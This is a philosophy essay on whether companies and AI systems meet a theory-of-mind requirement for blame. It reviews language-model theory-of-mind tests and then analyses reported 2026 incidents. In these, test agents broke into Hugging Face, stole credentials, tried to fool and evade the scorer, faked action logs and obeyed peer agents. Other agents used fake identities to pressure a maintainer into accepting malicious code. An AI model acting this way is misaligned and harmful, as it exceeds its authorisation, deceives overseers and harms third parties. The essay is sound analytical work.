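List counts something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it wants them to be, and the ability to act on both. The philosopher Peter French argued that a company can be an agent because of its internal decision structure. A chart of who does what and policies for reaching decisions together turn the acts of individuals into decisions of the company. List and Pettit put more weight on how a group combines its members' views.

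Suppose three managers of a ferry company must decide whether to buy a warning system. The company's policy is to buy it if the danger is serious, the system is reliable and the price is reasonable, and the managers vote on each question separately. Each manager votes no on a different question and yes on the other two. Every question passes two to one, so the company buys the system even though all three managers think it shouldn't. This is why List thinks a group's attitudes can't always be inferred directly from its members' attitudes, even though the members' attitudes determine them.

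List adds that some harms seem to exceed what any individual did wrong. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. As he says, this alone doesn't show that the company was to blame, because a hurricane can do enormous damage without deserving blame. To deserve blame, a company must meet the usual conditions of knowledge and control, and must also be able to judge its own choices morally and respond to those judgements. He thinks well-organised companies can meet these conditions, for example through ethics committees, and that outsiders can challenge their decisions with moral reasons.

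He then compares companies with machines. Brains, computers and organisations are all hardware that can support an agent, so we can think of a company as an artificial intelligence that runs on people. If some companies are responsible, he argues, there is no reason in principle why an electronic system couldn't be. He doesn't mention theory of mind in his conditions, though a company could hardly answer a complaint without some grasp of what the person complaining thinks it did.

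### Is design a kind of manipulation?

Hakli and Mäkelä deny that either groups or robots are responsible. A group's members give it its purpose, choose the procedure by which it reflects on its decisions, and carry out everything it does. The group's view can differ from theirs, as in the ferry company, but only because they wanted a procedure that allowed this. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore think it is unfair to hold the group responsible in its own right. This is convincing for a club run by its founders, but less so for an old company whose founders are dead and whose employees inherited its purpose and procedures.

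Robots can act without continuous human control, so Hakli and Mäkelä need a different argument about them. They are willing to grant a robot every ability that moral agency might require, including higher-order intentionality, consciousness and emotions. They object to how the robot got these abilities. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which Ann loves philosophy and works twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and prefers a more varied one, until their dean has her secretly brainwashed into having Ann's values. The two women now share the same values, but Mele says that only Ann is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä think that engineers do something similar to a robot when they give it goals it can't get rid of. Learning doesn't free the robot from this, because it needs some built-in goal to learn anything.

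The obvious reply is that genes and upbringing shape humans too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters, and they describe a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, regrets it and later becomes a peace activist. But they also say that a compelled goal need not come from another agent. In that case, evolution has given humans some compelled goals as well, since hardly anyone can choose to stop minding pain. If people can still be responsible because they can revise most of their other values, a robot with one very general built-in goal might be responsible for the same reason.

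Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, makes a similar argument but exempts companies from it. He distinguishes limiting someone's options from controlling what he wants. A man who can only choose between ways of hurting his neighbour may still be responsible if he really wants to hurt her, but not if someone secretly planted that desire in him. Courtenage thinks a machine's design controls what it wants, because its makers have to fix its aims to be sure it will serve their purpose. Random choices don't free the machine from this control, since the design also makes the machine act on them. Nor does rewriting its own code, because the original design governs how it does so.

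A company has a design too, but Courtenage thinks its design doesn't excuse it, because the company consists of people whose wills the design doesn't control. Its directors can change its policies on pollution because they have come to care about rivers. He holds that manipulation excuses an agent only if it is total, and that a company's members keep it from being total. A machine has users and developers, but they aren't parts of it, so their freedom doesn't become the machine's. He allows a possible exception for a machine whose design is so general that it has to work out nearly everything for itself, such as a robot told only to make people happy. He doesn't say how general the design would have to be.

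That exception matters because it makes the objection depend on how much the makers decided, and a machine could differ from a person in this by degree. But if no machine could ever act independently of its design, the theory-of-mind requirement would be trivially true of machines, because none would be a moral agent, whatever it understood about other minds. Testing a machine's theory of mind would then not help anyone decide whether to blame it.

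### Borrowing a theory of mind

Suppose an insurance company rejects a widow's claim in a letter that leads her to think she can't appeal. A clerk has warned the managers that people misread the letter this way, but they keep the wording because it saves money. The company has exploited a false belief, and if companies can ever deserve blame, it seems to deserve some here. Only the people in the company understood the widow's mistake, but their understanding shaped what the company did. If the clerk had told nobody, the company would not have acted on her understanding, though it might be at fault for giving her no way to report the problem.

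List considers a similar worry, that a company responds to moral reasons only because its members do. He replies that the company as a whole must respond, but how it does so doesn't matter. The same reply applies to theory of mind. The clerk is part of the company, so the company isn't relying on an outsider's theory of mind. The company can meet even the mechanism standard, because someone within it represents what the widow believes. The case is harder if one clerk knows that the widow received only the first page of the letter, another knows that the second page explains how to appeal, and the two never speak. Nobody represents her mistake, but the company could have worked it out, so it may be negligent.

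Companies are therefore a counterexample to the requirement only if it means that one individual must have the whole ability. They don't support the strong reading either, because tricking the widow would still be wrong if everyone at the insurance company were as bad at reading faces as Ruth, the autistic accountant. All this assumes that companies can be blameworthy. Courtenage admits that this assumption seems to rest on consensus and that he doesn't know how anyone could verify it.

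Suppose the company replaces its clerks with a program that can't represent what anyone believes. An operator, Leila, reads its drafts and marks the ones that would mislead people. On Courtenage's view, she is only associated with the program. One could instead treat the two as a single agent, a possibility Hakli and Mäkelä discuss in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). But then the candidate for blame is the pair, or the company that set them to work together. Without Leila, the program still can't tell that the widow will misread its letter.

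Advice can fill gaps in an agent's theory of mind, but it can't replace the whole of it. Ruth might ask a friend whether Tom is upset, and she would then be responsible for what she did with the answer. But she already knows what it is to be upset. If the program can use Leila's warning about the widow only as a signal to try different words, the warning has given it an instruction but no understanding of the widow.

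Suppose engineers add a separate component that predicts what each reader will believe, and the program uses those predictions to decide what to write. This component is more like the clerk. The machine as a whole can now foresee the widow's mistake. It would be strange to deny this just because only one part makes the predictions, since human brains also divide work among their parts. Engineers could remove the component, but a company can also dismiss its clerks. The important question is whether the predictions affect the machine's decisions. If another part has already decided to send the letter and the component only corrects the letter's tone, the machine is like the company whose clerk told nobody.

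But the clerk brings the company more than a theory of mind. She may know what it is like to lose someone, feel ashamed of the letter and refuse to send it. Courtenage reports the philosopher Stephanie Collins's view that a company can be responsible only if it has members who can be aware that they are about to do wrong. A component that predicts beliefs need not supply any of these capacities. A machine with such a component could exploit the widow's mistake as skilfully as the company did and still lack what made it fair to blame the company.

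## Language models in theory-of-mind tests

The insurance company's program had no way to represent what anyone believed until engineers added a component for it. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini may not need one. These programs learn from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues, and companies then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Stories, letters and arguments are full of people who want, suspect and misunderstand things, so a program that predicts what they will say next might come to track what they believe.

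The best language models now match or beat ordinary adults on some tests of theory of mind but fail others that look easier. Much of the evidence is about GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and already has successors. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested newer models in September 2026 on 1,800 questions about higher-order theory of mind. When told to reason step by step, GPT-6 Sol answered 59.4% correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 59.1%. A different procedure, HopTrace, raised both scores to just over 70%. The researchers didn't request extended thinking, the long reasoning such models can do before answering, in the main runs, so the scores may understate the models' ability. The scores also don't show how far the models are from adults, who lose track of nested beliefs too.

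### Planting a belief

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked participants to create a belief in someone else, rather than answer questions about one as in most tests. Participants controlled the scene, which they would only watch in the usual story about Sally and her marble. They might have to leave Sally with a false belief about where the marble is, for example by sending her out before moving it. Some goals concerned beliefs about beliefs, and some required several beliefs at once. Participants could move people and objects but couldn't tell anyone anything.

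GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks. On the 440 that called for a false belief, it succeeded 350 times and Claude Sonnet 4.5 209 times. Forty people, who divided the tasks among themselves, scored between the two models, though not reliably better than Claude. All of them had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind, so GPT-5 didn't score higher just because some people had misunderstood the instructions. Experts, or people with a stronger incentive than £9 an hour, might have done better.

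GPT-5 was also less consistent than the people. Its success on the same problem depended more on the setting, such as a wedding reception or a military base. Slater and colleagues suggest that models may rely more than people do on associations between words, and less on a single general ability.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play games against an opponent. In one game, an employee decides each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The participant played the employee against an algorithm that took into account how the employee might be predicting its moves, so a good player had to do the same. GPT-5 scored about as well as the 67 people who played. GPT-4.1 did much worse, but it caught up when prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing its own.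 In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to more and less sophisticated opponents and beat the human average.

This second result is less impressive than it sounds. The people had three seconds to choose each move, whereas GPT-5 had no such limit and was given a written history of the game. People might have done better with a written history and plenty of time.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested cooperation instead. For example, a surgeon and a baker might each see the words "scalpel", "oven", "knife" and "house", and have to choose the same word without communicating. Both players always know who knows the other's job. If both do, "knife" is sensible because it suits both jobs. If only the surgeon does, she should choose "oven", because the baker has no reason to think about surgery. If neither does, both should ignore their own jobs and choose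 "house".

In ten scenarios of this kind, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose as expected nearly every time in the first two situations. In the third, it did poorly unless it was instructed to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other models were much smaller and chose as expected only about 20–30% of the time when one player knew more than the other. They often treated the other player as having the same information they had, much like a three-year-old who says that Maxi will look for his chocolate where it really is.

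*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the worst results. Its 300 tasks take place in a simulated house, where each agent sees only part of what is going on and can send few messages. Seven leading models all scored 0.0% on the hard tasks, where a task counted only if the model completed it in all three attempts. The models averaged 45.0% on direct questions about what the other agents believed. The score of zero partly reflects the choice of tasks, because Juneja and colleagues add harder ones as models improve. But they traced 93% of a sample of failures to poor coordination, such as withholding information that a partner needed, rather than to trouble with the house itself.

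### The flower on the chest

The dispute about language models began with much simpler tests. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic theory-of-mind tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had trained them for the task. To rule out the possibility that the models had memorised the answers, Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). He concluded that the ability had emerged from learning language.

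Tomer Ullman replied the same year by making small changes to such stories, for example putting the hidden object in a transparent bag. The character could now see what was inside, but the model answered as if she couldn't. A program that still answers "blue" when Maxi's cupboards have glass doors makes the same mistake.

Newer models answer correctly despite most changes of this kind. Ullman's examples are online, where models may have learned them, so *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses new ones. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes", and later reads the label. With reasoning switched off, Claude's answer was that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, Claude changed its answer, giving the reason that Jake had written the label himself. Models that reasoned before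 answering, including GPT-5, got most of the altered stories right.

Almost every model still failed on two kinds of change. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. When Adu comes home, the flower is in plain view, but Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest. Its reasoning included "This is a classic false belief task".

De Haan and colleagues think this story is easy only for someone who can picture the room. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a similar explanation for the transparent-bag result: models have read about such bags but never seen one. If that is right, Claude's mistake was about flowers and suitcases, and shows little about how well it understands belief. But its remark suggests another explanation, that it recognised a familiar kind of story and stopped paying attention to the details, as people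 who have heard many riddles can do.

Models have learned these tests so well that passing the original versions is now weak evidence of theory of mind. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a story in which Alice puts her violin in a blue container and her sister moves it to a red one while Alice is out. When asked how likely Alice was to look in each of four containers, people gave the blue one only 59–71%. GPT-5 predicted that they would give it 80–85%, and about half of its written reasoning mentioned published research on the question. Its predictions seem to reflect what psychologists say about adults more than how adults actually answer.

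In 2024, James Strachan and others compared models with people more systematically, using a wide range of tests. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave the false-belief stories from that study to 54 models that anyone can download. The models averaged 77%, compared with 98% for people. But some of these models were tiny, and nearly all had to answer without reasoning first, so the average is weak evidence of what the best models can do.

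Winnie Street and others found that GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM performed at or near adult level on higher-order questions. Claude made no mistakes on a similar, later test by de Haan and colleagues, where one story character might believe that another wanted a third to wish for something. But the newer models in *Beyond Belief Nesting* got only about 59% of its questions right, so a good score on one test of nested beliefs doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

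*FANToM* (2023) tests models on conversations in which the people talking don't all have the same information. If Priya has missed part of the conversation, for example, a model that has read all of it must work out which remarks she can't know about. A model scores on a given type of question only if it correctly answers every question of that type about a conversation. De Haan and colleagues report that models that reason before answering generally beat those that don't, and that the difference was largest on *FANToM*. They think reasoning makes models more consistent at finding answers they could already sometimes find, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind.

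### Mary's mouldy crisps

A model can also correctly infer what someone believes and then fail to use that inference. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 1,147 very short stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes it off a supermarket shelf and walks to the till. The story doesn't specify whether she knows about the mould, but she can't see it through the can.

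The model then answers three questions. Is Mary likely to know about the mould? Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? And if she pays, is that reasonable? Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
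| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

GPT-5 almost always correctly answered that people like Mary were unaware of the problem, but it scored below chance when judging their actions. Human participants were more consistent across the three questions. The word "reasonable" may be part of the problem, since a model could take the question to be about whether buying mouldy crisps is a good idea. This ambiguity can't explain the scores in the second column, because what Mary will do plainly depends on what she knows.

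Reasoning step by step helps only if the model reasons about the right thing. In another story, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o reasoned at length about how dangerous snakes are and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without addressing how the neighbour could know about the snake.

Gu and colleagues then reminded each model of its own answer to the first question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting what people would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging whether they had acted reasonably. GPT-4o also improved, but it still judged only 42.2% of the actions correctly.

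Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found the same gap in smaller models. On Gu and colleagues' stories, one version of Meta's Llama recognised what people knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their actions correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its accuracy in predicting actions to 63.2%. A solved example raised it to 66.0% but made the model's judgments of whether people had acted reasonably even worse. Saxena and colleagues point out that neither such improvements nor the remaining errors settle what a model is capable of, since it may not have had all the knowledge it needed beforehand and may still be able to do better.

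Claude's improvement matters more than its original score for questions about blame. The reminder contained nothing about Mary that Claude hadn't already worked out, though it did give Claude a hint that the information was important. Claude seems to have had the ability but failed to use it, which doesn't exempt anyone from blame. GPT-4o is harder to assess, because it often misjudged people even after the reminder.

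A model can also succeed at a task but fail questions about it. Slater and colleagues wrote a matching set of questions for each of their tasks. On 74 of the 440 tasks that required planting a false belief, GPT-5 planted the belief but got at least one of the matching questions wrong. On 62 others, it answered every question correctly but failed to plant the belief. This is a reason not to treat answering questions as an easier part of theory of mind than acting.

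### Are these the right tests?

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models measure the wrong thing. They distinguish literal theory of mind, predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, adapting to them sensibly. Psychologists designed the tests for humans, and Riemer and colleagues think it is a fallacy to assume that what holds for humans also holds for AI. Many of the models they tested predicted well but struggled to adapt, even to partners with extremely simple behavior.

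This objection is strong against the classic story tests, but newer studies have partly answered it. GPT-5 adapted to its opponents in the games that Sohail and colleagues used, and it planted false beliefs through its actions. But the failures in the simulated house show that Riemer and colleagues' distinction still matters.

Success at persuading people can also be misleading evidence of a theory of mind. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) describes a game in which one player persuades another by choosing which facts to reveal. OpenAI's o1-preview easily beat people when it knew what the other player knew and wanted, but did worse than people when it had to find this out by asking. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), a later model, o3, also lost to people when it had to discover the other player's state of mind. Yet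 in more realistic experiments, o3 persuaded real people at least as well as human persuaders did, while appealing less to what the people being persuaded thought or wanted.

A system can therefore change people's minds without understanding them well. So can an advertisement that someone chose only because it sold more soap than the others. If a model talked the widow out of her appeal in this way, its success alone wouldn't show that it knew she was making a mistake.

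In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman argue that researchers disagree about whether these models have theory of mind partly because they haven't made clear whether a model should match human behavior or the computations behind it. This is close to the distinction between the performance standard and the mechanism standard. If they are right, no test score will settle a dispute between someone who asks only whether Claude can predict where Adu will look and someone who asks how Claude makes the prediction.

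*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses a dilemma that Kosinski has described for those who doubt that language models have a theory of mind. If the tests are valid, the models that pass them have one. If passing doesn't show that, perhaps psychologists shouldn't trust the tests either. But the same test can be good evidence about a child and poor evidence about a machine. A language model may pass the Maxi test because it was trained on hundreds of papers about it, which can't be why a four-year-old passes.

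Even on new questions, a model might rely on patterns in how people write about beliefs. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models to see how far such patterns could explain the results. According to *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models were more sensitive to what characters knew, but language statistics didn't fully explain people's answers, so people seem to use something else as well. It is unclear whether the larger models do too, so some researchers have looked inside them.

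### Looking for Maxi's belief inside the model

When a language model processes a story, it produces millions of internal numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a character believes something. If the probe succeeds on stories it hasn't seen, the activations carry information about the belief. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used probes on Mistral-7B, a small open model, and concluded that it represents the beliefs of different agents.

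A successful probe doesn't show that the information it finds affects what the model does. To test that, researchers have to change the representation and see what happens. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) takes a step toward this with models that process images as well as text. In one of these models, true and false beliefs produced clearly separate clusters of activations, and the researchers used the boundary between the clusters to decide how to alter the activations.

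Later work examines how models keep beliefs apart from facts. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* argues that models pass both where the chocolate is and where Maxi thinks it is through one shared slot, and that the difference lies in how they route the information. Beliefs about beliefs use the same slot. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes a different mechanism, called a lookback.

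Whether a shared slot counts as representing minds "in the right way" depends on what defenders of the mechanism standard require. If they require a separate store for each person's beliefs, this model would fail, but they would also have to show that human brains work like that. They could more reasonably require that something inside the model varies with Maxi's beliefs, even when the chocolate stays in the same place, and affects the model's answer. Routing could meet this requirement, which would also rule out a model that had only memorised the word "blue".

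### Which readings the models meet

The best models very probably meet the weak reading by the performance standard, since they seem to at least partly grasp that others have wants and feelings. GPT-5 correctly explained every story about lies, jokes, white lies and sarcasm that de Haan and colleagues gave it, and it is hard to explain a white lie without mentioning that someone wants to spare another person's feelings. In 2023 most models did worse than children aged seven to ten on some tests of this kind. The evidence by the mechanism standard is weaker for wants and feelings than for beliefs, because the probes looked mainly for beliefs. None of these tests shows that a model understands why losing a job is bad for someone, rather than just being able to predict what he will say about it.

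The middle reading depends on whether a model could understand being blamed, and plain blame is a fairly simple message. If a model deletes Mary's photographs, it needs to understand that she thinks it didn't care about them. The best models can handle beliefs about beliefs of this kind, both in stories and when planting beliefs in others. Their trouble with longer chains of beliefs, or with flowers and suitcases, matters no more here than a person's would.

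In most of the tests, though, the model has to work out what one character thinks of another, whereas understanding blame requires it to work out what someone thinks of the model itself. The games come closer to this, because a player has to consider what its opponent expects it to do. An apology from a model would be weak evidence that it understood blame, because it could be imitating the many apologies people have written. Its responses to mistaken complaints would be more informative. If Mary blamed it for deleting photographs that she had deleted herself, a model that understood her complaint should be able to tell her so, and to apologise only when it was at fault. By the performance standard, the best models probably meet the middle reading in plain cases, but such a test would give much more direct evidence.

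A defender of the middle reading might object that a model doesn't really have an ability if it depends on the wording. Some variation seems harmless, because people also understand a complaint better when someone explains it clearly. A model that understood complaints at a wedding but not on a military base would have an excuse for some of what it did on the base, but it could still be held responsible for what it did at the wedding. The objection becomes serious if the model regularly stops understanding after changes that don't affect the meaning, such as a different name or a reordered sentence. The models that Ullman criticised often failed in this way, and models that reason before they answer seem to do so less.

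No language model has shown that it meets the strong reading. GPT-5 beat the human sample at planting beliefs but judged Mary less accurately than chance. Doing better than adults on some tasks doesn't make up for doing far worse on others, because the strong reading requires about the same range and reliability as a typical adult. Newer models may have closed some of these gaps. But since nobody can test a model on every unfamiliar story, even one that beat every human sample could fail on a new one.

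By the mechanism standard, the middle and strong readings remain open for the largest commercial models. Researchers need access to a model's activations to probe it, which companies rarely give to outsiders, so most of this research uses smaller models that anyone can download. It shows that a language model can represent someone's false belief internally, but not that GPT-5 was doing so when it planted a false belief.

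## The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs and send requests over a network. These agents left a long record of their actions and the reasoning they wrote along the way, which gives more evidence of what they understood than a test score could.

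### Looking for the scorer

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a target program through one particular flaw. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards. The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

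OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, because the flaw they had to use couldn't get them what they needed. On 8 July some of them found that they could leave each other messages through a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released.

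According to OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day as METR's, the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents obtained some of Hugging Face's internal passwords and keys, read private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR thinks most of the agents were more interested in the scorer, the program that would mark their work, than in stealing the answers, which early accounts gave as their motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret string that counted as an answer. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify anyone who hadn't got the string in the intended way, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how it worked.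 An AI classifier found an interest in the scorer in 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. OpenAI didn't check how the agents got the string, so they could have just handed it in instead of spending days trying to fool the scorer.

### What the agents seemed to know

The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw. METR found that the agents often wrote that their conduct was unintended. It found no agent that thought hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, though it searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that the AI didn't know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may be right about the agents' aim. The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed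 on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) quotes the security researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer, who compared the attack to a student breaking into a teacher's house to steal the answer key. Such a student knows he has no right to be in the house, even though he doesn't want to break anything.

The agents may also have treated each other's orders as binding. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents in some settings, and according to METR, a researcher suggested that this could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the message board. An agent might be less to blame if it thought the orders came from someone with authority, but not if it knew OpenAI had authorised something else.

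The agents kept track of what other agents knew and believed. Those that had already seen the secret string called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find it in their records, and they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at it. Others set up automatic signals to alert the group to what the scorer did. Agents that set off a signal by accident apologised and explained that the scorer hadn't been involved. One agent persuaded another to risk its task in an experiment by arguing that it had already spoiled its chances and that the result would help hundreds of others. The second agent hesitated, then agreed, partly because it seemed fair.

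This is less impressive than it would be among strangers, because nearly all these agents were copies of the same model. METR noticed that they immediately understood messages that seemed too short to follow, perhaps because they had so much in common. An agent could predict a copy of itself by working out what it would do in the same position, but Hugging Face's staff were much less like it.

Signs that the agents considered their victims are rarer. One agent realised that it could delete or restart some of Hugging Face's machines but held back because of the ethical risk, although it kept using stolen credentials. Another found a way to email the owner of a private dataset. It worried about approaching a "real researcher" and asked the other agents for consent. One of them vetoed the email as probably unwanted contact or social engineering (manipulating people to gain access to something).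 The agent that had asked didn't send it.

The word "unwanted" suggests that the vetoing agent had considered what the researcher would want. It may instead have applied a rule without any idea why the researcher would mind, since the rules for security tests often forbid social engineering. Either way, its concern was limited, because METR thinks this agent probably took part in the attack as well. People can be just as selective, as when a burglar is willing to steal but refuses to lie to an elderly person.

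Many agents acknowledged that the attack was wrong or at least outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that it was "outside intended scope", then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. METR found one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. It also searched all its transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some wrote that it wasn't their task, or that they had no one to tell.

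### Can written reasoning be trusted?

Nearly all this evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model writes for itself as it works. This text is likely to be more candid than a statement written for investigators. The agents wrote openly about faking evidence, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read their reasoning. "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" one of them wrote. OpenAI also tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, because that could teach them to write whatever looks good.

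But a diary can mislead too. Language models have learned from many stories in which someone about to do wrong wonders whether it is ethical, so a model might write such a sentence only because it fits. The sentence is better evidence of understanding if it affects what the agent does. The agent that received the veto wrote that it must not send the email, and it didn't send it. When an agent wrote that the attack was out of scope and carried on, it is harder to tell whether the thought had any influence. But carrying on doesn't show that the agent failed to understand what it wrote, since people often do things they have just admitted are wrong.

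What the agents wrote is stronger evidence of their aims than what they left out. METR found that they often wrote about getting past automatic checks but hardly ever about hiding from humans. Yet one agent sent harmful code to Hugging Face labelled "isolated diagnostics", a description that would reassure only a reader who believed it. The agent may have chosen the label to deceive people without writing down that purpose.

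METR also left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, because most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for people to read in the time available. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When it described the code labelled "isolated diagnostics", for example, it didn't make clear that the label was dishonest. METR couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied in some of its analysis. OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim passages from the agents' reasoning, so many of the published examples are paraphrases. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record of their actions, though METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique.

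These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but weaker reasons to doubt that many agents described the attack as unauthorised, because agents wrote this in several runs and METR could check the passages it quoted. Even a perfect transcript wouldn't show what happened inside the model, so it couldn't settle whether the agents meet the mechanism standard. METR also couldn't question the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack.

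### The maintainer and the invented supporters

Another incident that month involved reasoning about a human's mind, rather than that of a nonexistent scorer or copies of the same model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, was testing agents on two cybersecurity challenges. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving it.

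Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at the challenges. The agents' efforts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fake identities pressure a maintainer only if the maintainer believes they are real people who want the change. An agent that chose the tactic for this reason was trying to give someone a false belief about what others wanted, which is close to what the middle reading requires. It is also a more natural example than planting a belief about a marble, because no experimenter told the agents which belief to create.

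However, inventing supporters is an old trick, and a model that has read about it could copy it without understanding why it works. How an agent responded to resistance would be better evidence. Suppose the maintainer remarked that the supporters all seemed to write in the same style. An agent that understood the trick would see that the maintainer had become suspicious, and would vary the supporters' style or stop using them. An agent that was only copying the trick might add another supporter who wrote in the same style.

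The agents might also have had an excuse, since Out-Law reports that AISI deliberately gave them internet access without explicitly telling them what they must not do there. This is a poor excuse for impersonating people, because a human contractor who did that couldn't plead that nobody had forbidden it. They would have a much better excuse if they thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, because someone who lies to an actor in a training exercise doesn't believe he is deceiving anyone who would mind. AISI says that the agents targeted "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", but that doesn't show whether the agents believed they were real. The agents that attacked Hugging Face have less claim to this excuse, because one described what it had found as a "massive real HF security breach" and the agent with the email knew that the researcher was real.

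### A verdict under each reading

The agents that attacked Hugging Face probably meet the weak reading of the requirement by the performance standard. They wrote about what others wanted or didn't want, and in the email case this seems to have changed what one of them did. But they may not have understood why a victim would mind. Researchers could test this by adapting Leslie and colleagues' question about hair-pulling with the teacher's permission. They could tell a model that it may write to strangers under false names and see whether it still objects. If it drops every objection, it may have known only that testers aren't supposed to do this.

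The false alarms are the best evidence about the middle reading. An agent that apologised for one had realised that others drew the wrong conclusion because of something it did, and it corrected them. Such an agent could probably understand a plain complaint from Hugging Face that it had taken private data without caring whether anyone minded. The agents therefore probably meet the middle reading by the performance standard too, though this evidence is indirect because nobody made such a complaint to them while they were running. Whether they meet either reading by the mechanism standard remains open.

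Nothing in the records shows that the agents meet the strong reading's requirement, and some of their mistakes suggest that they don't. One agent announced a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless another agent objected. It waited about 40 seconds, then took the silence as permission. Most adults would realise that the others might not have seen the message yet. If the strong reading is right, shortcomings like this could exempt the agents from blame for the whole attack. But an agent doesn't need an adult's understanding of silence to know that it had no right to use Hugging Face's credentials.

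Even if the agents met the weak and middle readings of the requirement, they might not be blameworthy, because they might have been unable to act differently. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for solving tasks by unintended means, and that the model did so more often as one stage of training went on. Hakli and Mäkelä might compare this to the brainwashed philosopher, although here the makers instilled the tendency by mistake. But one agent refused to take part and another obeyed a veto, so these models could sometimes act on moral reasons. That doesn't show that each of the 700 attackers could have done so in its own situation.

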